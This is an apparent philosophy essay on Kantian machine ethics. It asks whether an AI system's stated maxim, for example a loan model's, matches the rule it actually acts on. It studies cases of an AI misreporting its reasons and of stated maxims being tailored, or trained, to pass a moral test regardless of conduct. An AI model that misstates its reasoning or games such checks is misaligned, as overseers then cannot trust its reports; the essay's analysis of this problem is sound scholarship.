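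Such a parser would describe the situation and the proposed act, but the drone's maxim also depends on how it selects targets. If its software picks whichever target is easiest to hit, ending the war soon may be its operators' purpose, but it isn't the drone's. A parser that never examined the software could miss this and still write a sensible maxim.

### A logic with purposes in it

Many earlier programs in machine ethics contain rules about actions, such as "do not harm". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that such rules can't distinguish a company that reduces pollution out of duty from one that does so for publicity. A ban on harm would also forbid a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient, unless someone had added an exception. Olson's alternative, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, evaluates an act together with its purpose.

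The logic writes a maxim as For(φ₁, φ₂), which means "I will do φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂". In Olson's main example, Karli makes a false promise to repay her friend Jan so that she will have money to travel:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

Six rules connect maxims with willing and causing:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | If an act causes a result, then whenever the agent does the act, the result comes about |
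| R2 | An agent who wills something does not will its opposite |
| R3 | An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it |
| R4 | Willing anything requires certain facts, such as being alive |
| R5 | An agent who acts on a maxim does the act and wills the purpose |
| R6 | If an agent acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose |

Taken literally, these rules are too strong. If I buy a lottery ticket in order to get rich, R5 implies that I buy it, R6 that buying it causes me to be rich, and R1 that I am rich. Olson explains R6 more cautiously, as requiring a rational agent to believe that the act is a cause of the purpose. That requirement is plausible, but the formula doesn't include the agent's belief.

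Olson also leaves out the circumstances C. He agrees that context matters but worries that people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want. This makes the notation a poor fit for the loan model. "Refuse applicants with irregular incomes to protect the lender" and "refuse applicants from across town to protect the lender" have the same act and purpose, so they become the same formula. To keep them apart, whoever writes the formula has to include the income or the address in the description of the act.

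### From a false promise to a verdict

The test has to turn Karli's maxim into a law for everyone, and that law can't require everyone to lie to Jan. Olson's solution is to replace names with variables. The agent's name and any other names in the purpose become "every", and the remaining names in the act become "some". Karli therefore becomes every agent and Jan becomes some agent:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

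In words, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.

Like Singh, Olson adopts the practical reading of contradiction. Whether a universal law would defeat the maxim's purpose depends on how the world works, so he supplies three facts:

- B1: Somebody other than Karli also wills to have money to travel.
- B2: A promise to repay gets a person this money only if the other party believes it.
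- B3: People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof has five steps. R3 takes Karli from what she wills to what follows from it.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, somebody else wants money to travel, so in the world she wills, somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, such promises get nobody any money. Karli therefore wills that her promise to Jan should not cause her to have the money.
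4. Karli also wills her own maxim. By R6, she wills that her promise to Jan should cause her to have the money.
5. By R2, she can't will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The argument reaches Kant's conclusion, but B3 is so strong that the universal law is unnecessary. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, Karli's own lie is enough to destroy their trust. By R5, willing her maxim includes willing that she tell the lie, and steps 2 to 5 then follow without a law for everyone else. On Kant's account, such lies often succeed, and the contradiction arises only when everybody tells them. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If B3 required only that most promises be honest, Karli's lie alone would no longer destroy trust. But B1 would then have to be stronger too, because adding a lie from one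 other would-be traveller would not be enough.

Olson treats two more maxims in the same way. In one, Karli murders a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. Someone else also wants the job, so under the universal law that person murders Karli, who then can't hold it. The logic contains no rule against killing. It would permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save the patient's life, because the surgery still works when every surgeon does it.

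In the other, Karli never helps anyone because she wants more time for leisure. Olson assumes that everybody needs help at some time to live, so by willing that nobody help, Karli wills that she not be alive. But under R4, she must be alive to will anything. This contradiction doesn't directly involve her purpose, which lets the logic separate perfect duties, where the universal law defeats the maxim's own purpose, from imperfect ones, where it defeats something that all willing requires.

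Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. In the last example, it follows that Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Kant would hardly have accepted that as a duty to help others. The example also shows how much of the agent's reason the formula carries over from the input.

Olson openly assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim properly. He points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that her maxim might pass the test if she described her act that way. The substitution step can't prevent this, because it replaces names but not descriptions of acts.

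### Language models as a source of maxims

Language models might fill this gap, since they can turn an ordinary description of a situation into a sentence in Kant's form. Sanwoolu (2025) defends this idea in *Kantian deontology for AI*. She agrees with critics that AI systems are not moral agents, but argues that they don't need to be. A child may consistently tell the truth because a parent forbids lying, without understanding what is wrong with it. Similarly, she argues, developers can use Kant's test to constrain an AI system without holding it morally accountable.

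She is mainly concerned with an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that the test can identify which facts belong in a maxim, since each new fact can reverse the moral judgment. Causing somebody pain is normally wrong. It may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, but it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person.

Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgment for this. Suppose someone has promised Toby $5,000. She starts from the maxim that she ought to keep her promises, but then considers that she made this one under duress. She revises her maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, and tests the revised version. On this account, which Sanwoolu takes largely from Sabina Vaccarino Bremner, general principles help people notice relevant facts, and the facts lead them to revise their principles.

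Sanwoolu holds that AI systems lack practical judgment but that the transformer design gives them something functionally equivalent. A transformer uses *self-attention*, weighing the words of a text against one another as it processes them, so it can treat "lies" differently in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Kant described judgment as bringing a particular case under a universal, and Sanwoolu sees a parallel when a transformer sorts a word into the right category for its context.

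The parallel is too loose to support her conclusion. Working out what "lies" means is a different task from working out whether duress matters morally. Self-attention also makes a model sensitive to context whether or not it is relevant. The loan model would use it to connect an address with a refusal as readily as an irregular income with a risk of default. Whether a model picks out the right facts depends on what it has learned, so evidence that it does has to come from the maxims it produces rather than from its architecture.

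Sanwoolu does provide some evidence of this kind. She told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim and apply Kant's test. She then asked for other possible maxims. Gemini gave four in all:

| Harry's supposed maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Bake bread in an inefficient oven although it wastes energy | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Probably fails |
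| Use this oven because he can't afford a better one | Could pass or fail |
| Use it this once, but work towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu takes the third maxim as a sign of sensitivity to context because it mentions economic hardship. She concedes that Gemini rejected maxims for their consequences, such as depleted resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. She calls its responses at best a simulation of moral sensitivity and denies that they are evidence of moral deliberation.

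Sanwoolu never told Gemini why Harry used the oven or whether he could afford a better one. Gemini produced four maxims that somebody in Harry's position might have had, and their verdicts range from failure to a likely pass. Choosing among them requires knowing something about Harry, such as whether he would still use the old oven if a friend offered him a new one. A model that described its own conduct this way could also list respectable maxims, but it would still have to find out which one it had acted on.

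Sanwoolu expects models to improve with training. She proposes *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. By watching a conscientious doctor prescribe drugs for diabetes, for instance, it might learn the maxim of recommending a drug that treats the patient without harming them. But a doctor whose aim is to avoid being sued might write the same prescriptions. To learn the right aim, the system would need cases in which the two conflict, much as the CoinRun program needed levels with the coin in unusual places. Even if the system described the doctor's maxim correctly, it might act on a different one when prescribing drugs itself.

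### Whether a machine can have a maxim

Some philosophers think that machines cannot have maxims in Kant's sense, however well the machines can describe maxims. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White discusses a dilemma that Ryan Tonkens posed in 2009. A Kantian agent has to be rational and free, and a free agent can act wrongly. Machine ethicists try to make a robot act well reliably by fixing its actions in advance through rules. On this view, the better they succeed, the less their robot is a Kantian agent. But if they built a free robot instead, Tonkens argued, they would violate Kant's ethics by creating it merely as a means. White rejects this second part and argues that people ought to create fully autonomous machines and give rights to the appropriate kinds.

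Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give three arguments against Kantian machines. The first responds to Powers, who had suggested that machines would not suffer from weakness of will, because their output follows automatically from their conclusions about what they ought to do. Manna and Nath reply that such a machine would resemble Kant's prudent shopkeeper, who acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Second, they argue that programmers choose a machine's rules to make its users happy, so even the categorical imperative would become a means to an end once programmed. Third, they hold that a machine has no freedom of choice, because it can't go beyond its programming.

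The argument from duty seems sound, but it shows only that the machine's acts lack moral worth. The prudent shopkeeper's acts also lack moral worth, yet he has a maxim. The second argument is mistaken because the reason for installing a rule is separate from the way the rule operates. A developer may install the universal law test to please customers, and the program may go on applying it even when the results displease them. The appeal to freedom is the most serious argument, but it can't rest on causes alone. As Manna and Nath explain, Kant thought that freedom of the will coexists with the ordinary chain of causes in nature, and that nobody can observe it. Finding the causes of a machine's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the machine lacks such freedom, although it gives no reason to think that the machine has it.

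Jo argues in *Can AI Will?* that incorporating an incentive into a maxim, as Kant describes it, involves being able to say "I will". On this view, a machine would be a moral agent only if it formed its own desires and ascribed them to itself from a first-person perspective. Until then it only mimics agency, however intelligent it is. If Jo is right, a language model doesn't meet this condition just by writing "I want to protect the lender", because it must also have that desire.

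Jo's condition is reasonable for moral responsibility. But meeting it would not guarantee that an agent knows its maxims, since people ascribe desires to themselves and are still sometimes wrong about what moves them. A machine that fails the condition may still have an operative maxim in the weaker sense, provided something inside it reliably produces a pattern of behaviour. The lender needs to know about that pattern whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

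Defenders of Kantian machines mostly accept that they are aiming for less than Kant's moral agent. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* asks only for a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and adds that many people may do no better. Sanwoolu similarly replies that a developer can use the universal law test to reject harmful or inconsistent rules even if the machine that follows the remaining rules has no will.

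Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, avoids the objection about freedom in another way, by holding machines to legal duties instead of ethical ones. Kant distinguished duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they can't. Wright argues that duties of right concern only the outward side of an action, so one can specify them fully without mentioning the agent's maxim. Someone who repays a loan for fear of a lawsuit fulfils the contract as completely as someone who repays it from a sense of honour.

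If this worked for all legal duties, a machine could meet them without anyone knowing its maxim. It works well for motives but less well for intentions, since whether an act is lawful can depend on part of its maxim. Wright describes the false promise to repay a loan as fraud, and a court that tries a borrower for fraud will usually want to know whether he meant to repay. Similarly, a refusal that would be lawful if based on an applicant's income may be unlawful if based on race, even though the letter of refusal is the same.

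### A valid proof about the wrong agent

Researchers who use Kantian ideas to guide language models usually supply the rule themselves. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents based on language models share a limited resource, such as fish. To make the agents consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory telling it that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. The researchers calculated the amount and worded the principle, so the agents did not have to identify the rules they were already following when they fished.

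*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes models trained on a "Deontological Agent Constitution", which draws on Kant's ethics and calls for rules everyone could consistently adopt. In a related procedure, a model uses such a constitution to criticise and revise answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to steal from a shop. Developers can then train a model on the revised answers, which may well improve its behaviour. But the procedure compares an answer with principles the designers chose, and does not require the model to identify the rule that produced its first answer.

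The formal systems make the missing step easier to see. Singh's and Olson's programs both compute a verdict from a maxim M and a set of background facts K:

verdict = T(M, K)

In Olson's examples, K contains facts about promises, jobs and other people's wishes. It could also contain a record of what the agent has done, but the test would not compare M with that record. Singh requires a maxim to be well formed, which excludes some useless inputs, but any false maxim with the right structure meets this requirement. Olson's R5 states part of what acting on a maxim requires, namely doing the act and willing the purpose. But the logic assumes that the maxim is the agent's and uses R5 to draw conclusions from it, with no procedure for checking this assumption.

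Singh's program can print the list of premises that explains why a maxim passed or failed. Even with a better theorem prover, that list would explain why the agent acted only if the agent acts by executing the maxim that the program tested.

Suppose the lender combines the two kinds of system. The loan model recommends a refusal and writes that it did so because the applicant's income was irregular, in order to protect the lender from default. A second program translates this sentence into logic, and a theorem prover finds that the maxim is permissible. Every step of the proof may be correct, but if the model would have approved the same application from another part of town, the proof is about a maxim the model did not act on.

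## What a wrongly stated maxim does to the test, and the proposed remedies

A proof about the wrong maxim can still give the right verdict, because the agent's actual maxim might have got the same result. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) gives an example in which the verdicts differ. Hooker and Kim want machines to follow ethical rules that don't rest on anyone's moral intuitions, and such rules require a correct account of the agent's reasons.

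### The ambulance driver

An ambulance driver is about to be late for an appointment with his boss because of heavy traffic. He has no patient on board, but he turns on the siren and lights and drives past everyone.

Hooker and Kim write the rule behind such an act as an *action plan*, C ⇒ A, where C is the agent's conditions and A is the act. The arrow means that the agent takes the conditions to be sufficient reason for the act, not that they cause it. Together the conditions must be enough for the agent to act, and each must be necessary. The notation has no separate term for the agent's purpose, so the purpose has to appear among the conditions, as the wish for a new watch does in their plan for a shoplifter.

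The driver's plan seems to be C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ⇒ A, where ∧ means "and":

- C₁: I am late for an appointment with my boss.
- C₂: The traffic will make me late unless I use the siren and lights.
- C₃: I can get away with it although there is no emergency.
- A: I will use the siren and lights.

All of this is true of him. But suppose that on another day he is late to collect his children from day care because his engine wouldn't start. Would he use the siren then? If he has no reason to treat the two cases differently, neither the boss nor the traffic belongs in his rule. Hooker and Kim conclude that his real conditions are more general:

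- C₁′: It is really important to be on time.
- C₂′: I will be late unless I use the siren and lights.

His plan is therefore C₁′ ∧ C₂′ ∧ C₃ ⇒ A. Hooker and Kim require every plan to be *maximal*, meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Formally, if C ⇒ A is an action plan and D is a narrower set of conditions (D implies C, but C does not imply D), then D ⇒ A is not an action plan.

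They then apply a version of Kant's test, the generalization principle. An agent *a* may act on a plan only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. So the driver must be able to rationally believe that his conditions could still hold, and that he could still act on them, if everyone with the same reasons did the same.

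The general plan fails the test because, if all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever they badly needed to be on time, the city would start monitoring them and C₃ would no longer hold. The narrow plan passes because drivers are so rarely late for their boss in heavy traffic that the city would probably not react. If the driver is really acting on the general plan but submits the narrow one, the test permits an action it should forbid.

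Hooker and Kim ask only about the day care, but similar questions would check the other conditions. If the driver would not use the siren to catch the start of a film, his plan requires the appointment to be important. If he would not use it with a police car behind him, C₃ is part of his plan. He is quite likely to leave C₃ out because it sounds the worst, yet the verdict depends on it. Without C₃, the general plan no longer fails for the reason Hooker and Kim give, since a driver can still turn on a siren in a city that punishes him for it. It might still fail for another reason, such as motorists no longer making way for sirens. The driver can therefore pass the test either by adding details that play no part in his reasoning or by omitting a condition that does.

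### Wrong verdicts and empty ones

Comparing the verdict on the stated maxim with the verdict the operative maxim would have received gives four possibilities:

| | Operative maxim passes | Operative maxim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated maxim passes | Correct permission | False permission |
| Stated maxim fails | False prohibition | Correct prohibition |

The driver receives a false permission. A colleague could receive a false prohibition if she used her siren to take a sick neighbour to hospital before anyone had reported an emergency. She says that she uses the siren whenever it is important to be on time, but she has often sat in traffic without it on the way to her boss or her children. Her operative maxim, to use the siren when a delay could be fatal, would presumably pass the test. If she trusted the verdict against her stated maxim, she would drive the neighbour through traffic without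 the siren.

People easily overstate their maxims in this way. *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (Hoesch and Sticker, 2021) discusses the rule "Keep your promises to friends!" If the rule applies no matter what, nobody could rationally will it as a law, because people who owed you money might spend it on keeping a promise to a friend instead of repaying you. Most people who state the rule have some unspoken limit in mind. A model that has learned to state the rule without that limit would fail the test, even though its conduct might pass.

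The loan model's misstatement less clearly changes the test's verdict. If every lender guarded against default by refusing applicants from one part of town, the refusals would still protect the lenders, so on the practical reading of the test, the address rule doesn't obviously defeat its own purpose. The test might permit both the income rule and the address rule. In that case, an accurate report would give the bank the correct maxim, but the bank would need grounds other than this test to object to it.

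A model without a stable rule does not fit anywhere in the table. It might refuse an application and then approve the same one after its paragraphs are reordered. It can still state a maxim each time, and a theorem prover can test that maxim, but the verdict will not apply to the model's conduct. Hooker and Kim hold that behaviour without a coherent rationale is not action at all, so on their account the model has no plan to test. Their day-care question would not reveal this, because it relies on an agent treating two cases alike when it has no reason to distinguish them, and an unstable model may treat them differently for no reason.

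Verdicts about what an agent *must* do are even more sensitive to wording. O'Neill proposed that acting on a maxim is obligatory if the maxim passes the test and its contrary fails. *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* considers someone deciding whether to help a friend move. "To help friends" presumably passes and "not to help friends" fails, which would make helping obligatory. But the agent may be thinking of the narrower maxim "to help friends move". Its contrary, "not to help friends move", might well pass too, and then helping is optional. The paper points out that someone could also combine the two, helping friends in general but not when they move. It also argues that a maxim has infinitely many contraries, so nobody can test them all.

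### Choosing a description that passes

Kant's critics have long suspected that people could choose a description of their act to get the verdict they want, which philosophers call *tailoring*. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes the test because so few people have that name. She suggests excluding morally irrelevant circumstances, but her program can't recognise them.

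The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more elaborate case, which *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes. A thief steals a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could rationally will that everyone do exactly this whenever they can, because hardly anyone else will ever have the chance. Leaving circumstances out of maxims, as Olson does, would not solve the problem, because the thief could put the strawberries into the description of the act instead.

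If the thief would have robbed the woman whatever she was eating, his description of his reasoning is false, and Hooker and Kim's requirement of maximality solves the problem. But Parfit asks us to suppose that the thief really has this strange maxim. Self-knowledge does not help in that case, because the thief could report the maxim he acts on perfectly and the maxim would still pass the test.

Hoesch and Sticker therefore add a condition that a permissible maxim may mention only morally relevant properties. By this they mean properties that affect how much reason we have to want something to happen, such as whether a person is worse off than others, but not a person's sex or skin colour. This excludes both the strawberries and the name John Doe. It would also exclude the loan model's address rule, unless where people live actually bears on whether they should get a loan. The drawback is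 that somebody has to decide what is relevant before the test begins. Hoesch and Sticker accept this because they think the test needs prior judgements about what is better or worse anyway.

Language models make it easy to tailor a maxim to the test. A model could write fifty true descriptions of the same refusal, and a theorem prover could check them until one passed. Tailoring could also happen without anyone intending it. If a developer rewarded a model whenever its stated maxim passed the test, training would favour maxims that pass, whether or not they matched the model's conduct.

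### Testing a rule before acting

Before the ambulance driver turns on the siren, his rule is a proposal. He can make it true of himself by following it, just as Anscombe's shopper makes his list accurate by buying what is on it. Afterwards, the rule is a claim about why he used the siren, and if that claim is false, nothing he does later can make it true. This is a good reason to run the test before acting, provided that the agent then acts on the rule it tested. But a model that has already chosen its answer may write down a rule that has no effect on that answer.

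Testing in advance does not prevent tailoring, however. The driver could sincerely adopt the narrow rule about his boss and heavy traffic, then adopt another about children and engine trouble when he is late for day care the following week. Both rules would pass. After a year of this, he would have used the siren whenever it was important to be on time, which is the rule that fails. He would have followed every rule he tested, so the mistake would be visible only in the whole series. A machine that tests a new rule for each case would therefore need a record of its earlier rules, and someone would have to test the general rule they add up to.

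### Acceptable acts on unacceptable maxims

Parfit's *mixed maxims objection* suggests that a verdict on an act may still be worth something when the maxim is wrongly stated, despite the problems described so far. He imagines an Egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. The Egoist pays his debts to preserve his reputation, and he saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. His maxim fails Kant's test, so if acting on such a maxim makes an act wrong, he was wrong to pay his debts and to save the child.

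Parfit finds this absurd. In *Responses* (2017), he says that the Egoist's acts have no moral worth but are not contrary to duty. He concludes that Kant's formula should no longer be stated in terms of maxims, in the sense that includes general policies, and should instead be applied to descriptions of particular acts. But Hoesch and Sticker point out that such descriptions would not distinguish the Egoist who saves the child from a saint who does the same out of duty.

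They prefer to keep policies and change how the test applies to acts. Building on proposals by Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm, they hold that an act is permissible if someone could perform it on at least one permissible maxim, whatever maxim the agent actually has. The Egoist may pay his debts because an honest person could pay them on a permissible maxim. Without the condition about morally relevant properties, the maxim about strawberries and Spinoza would make the theft permissible.

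A wrongdoer might instead leave the relevant facts out of the maxim. Hoesch and Sticker imagine someone who is pointing a gun at you and whose maxim is to move his finger when he feels like it. The maxim doesn't mention the gun, but it still fails the test. If everyone could act on it regardless of the circumstances, each of us would be in constant danger of being shot.

On this view, people can judge whether an act is permissible without knowing the agent's maxim. If permissibility depended on the actual maxim, Kant's opacity thesis would leave people unable to be sure that any act was permissible. The view also applies to the bank's loan decisions. If an applicant's income is too irregular, a lender could refuse the loan on a permissible maxim, so the bank's refusal is permissible even if the model based it on the applicant's address.

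Judging the agent does require knowing the operative maxim. Hoesch and Sticker imagine the Egoist harmlessly taking some medicine for a cold, though he would have taken it even if a dying person had needed it. They conclude that there is something wrong with how he acts even when he harms nobody. Similarly, a model that decides by address may permissibly refuse one applicant today, then refuse another with a steady income tomorrow, when no permissible maxim would allow it. A bank deciding whether to keep using the model should care more about the model's rule than about today's refusal. Moral worth in Kant's sense is even harder to judge, because it depends on whether the agent acted from duty, and so on the agent's purpose.

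The reply is weaker when the wrong is treating people differently. Suppose two applicants are alike except for their addresses, and the model approves one and refuses the other. A generous lender could have approved the first and a cautious lender could have refused the second, so each decision may be permissible on its own. But no single rule that ignores addresses would produce both decisions, unless it left them to chance. The bank would have to ask whether one permissible maxim could cover all the model's decisions.

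Kantians also disagree about whether replies of this kind work. In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) argued that earlier replies to Parfit had failed and offered another based on remarks in the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

### Making the tested rule produce the act

The most direct remedy is to build a system that acts by carrying out the rule it has tested. Hooker and Kim have this in mind when they point out that conditional rules are easy to program. In one of their examples, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine has a rule to tell a supervisor when a patient misses a dose, if the patient has given informed consent. If someone asks why the system told the supervisor, it can cite the action plan behind the rule, and the answer will be correct because the rule produced the act.

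But Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the maximal plan, and they treat the programmer, not the machine, as the agent, which moves the problem to the programmer. Suppose a programmer writes a rule against irregular incomes because it will keep out people from one part of town. The income rule accurately explains the program's decisions, but the maxim that most needs testing is the programmer's, which includes the aim of keeping those people out.

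The other drawback is rigidity. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that fixed rules are more predictable than judgement, and make violations easier to spot and manipulation harder. But situations often arise that the rules' writers did not anticipate, and following rules rigidly can lead to bad results. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate judgement and reserves absolute rules for a small number of cases. A model that relies on judgement is more flexible, but nobody can find its maxim by consulting a list of rules.

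The bank could partly apply this remedy by having a language model write a specific rule and reason from it before deciding, but the bank would still have to check that the rule determines the model's decisions.

### Inferring the rule from outside

An auditor can ignore the model's self-reports and vary the applications instead. This applies the day-care question to the model's behaviour, and it works even if the model has no self-knowledge. But the number of versions to test doubles with each yes-or-no feature in the application. Ten features give 1,024 versions and twenty give more than a million, and the auditor has to repeat each one several times if the model's answers are partly random. In practice auditors vary only the features they suspect, so they can miss an influence nobody thought of.

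Varying the cases also reveals only a pattern of behaviour, and *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* stresses that behaviour can fit a description without the agent acting on the corresponding maxim. For example, everything either helps or doesn't help, including things that aren't agents. To identify the purpose, the auditor needs special cases, such as a government-guaranteed loan that would ruin the borrower. These may be rare in the bank's files, so the auditor would have to invent them.

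Researchers who read the model's activations may find an influence the auditor did not suspect, but they still have to run trials to check that it affects the decision. This method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

If the method succeeds, the auditor rather than the model knows the maxim. The bank could add the finding to the model's instructions, and the model could then apply the test to the right maxim without introspection. The finding would be reliable only until the next round of training.

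### Testing public policies

Anyone can read a lender's published criteria, whatever the lender's motives for adopting them. If the universal law test examined policies of this kind, nobody would have to find out why the model acted as it did in a particular case.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent Claude the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them. So many people send Claude messages that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If the users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can tell them what not to combine. Claude should be more cautious if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one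 user in a million would misuse the answer.

This exercise differs from Kant's test, in which one imagines many agents acting on the same maxim and looks for a contradiction. Here one imagines many people making the same request and weighs the harms and benefits. But a widely used model makes part of Kant's thought experiment real, because copies with the same weights tend to treat similar requests alike. If many banks rent the same loan model, its rule comes close to being a general practice in lending, and whoever tests the policy can partly observe what happens when everyone follows it.

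A policy describes a model's behaviour only if the model follows it. Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, which itself acknowledges that models may have flawed values without being aware of it. The constitution asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately, but models' predictions about themselves have so far been unreliable. The bank would therefore still have to compare the model's decisions with the published criteria. This is easier than discovering an unknown maxim, because the auditor starts with one rule to check. However, the criteria won't cover some cases, and in those the model will act on its operative maxim.

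Under this remedy, the test also can no longer judge moral worth, because an honest lender and an Egoist could publish the same policy, follow it equally well, and get the same result.

### Using the test as advice

The most cautious option is to let the test inform a decision without settling it. *Claude's Constitution* notes that, for people as well as Claude, a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, and acting on that conclusion may do far more damage than discussing it. When Claude has doubts about a task, Anthropic would generally rather it raised them or declined than took drastic action alone. Anthropic would also prefer that Claude do this before starting, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

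The lender could use the universal law test similarly. The program would send the application to an officer if the loan model's stated maxim failed the test, but passing would give the model no new permissions. A false permission would then do less harm, because no decision would depend on it, and a false prohibition would take up some of the officer's time.

That time adds up for a bank with thousands of applications a day. The arrangement also abandons Kant's idea of an agent that governs itself by the test. Advice can mislead even if nobody has to follow it. An officer who sees a plausible reason with a valid proof attached may stop looking for other explanations.
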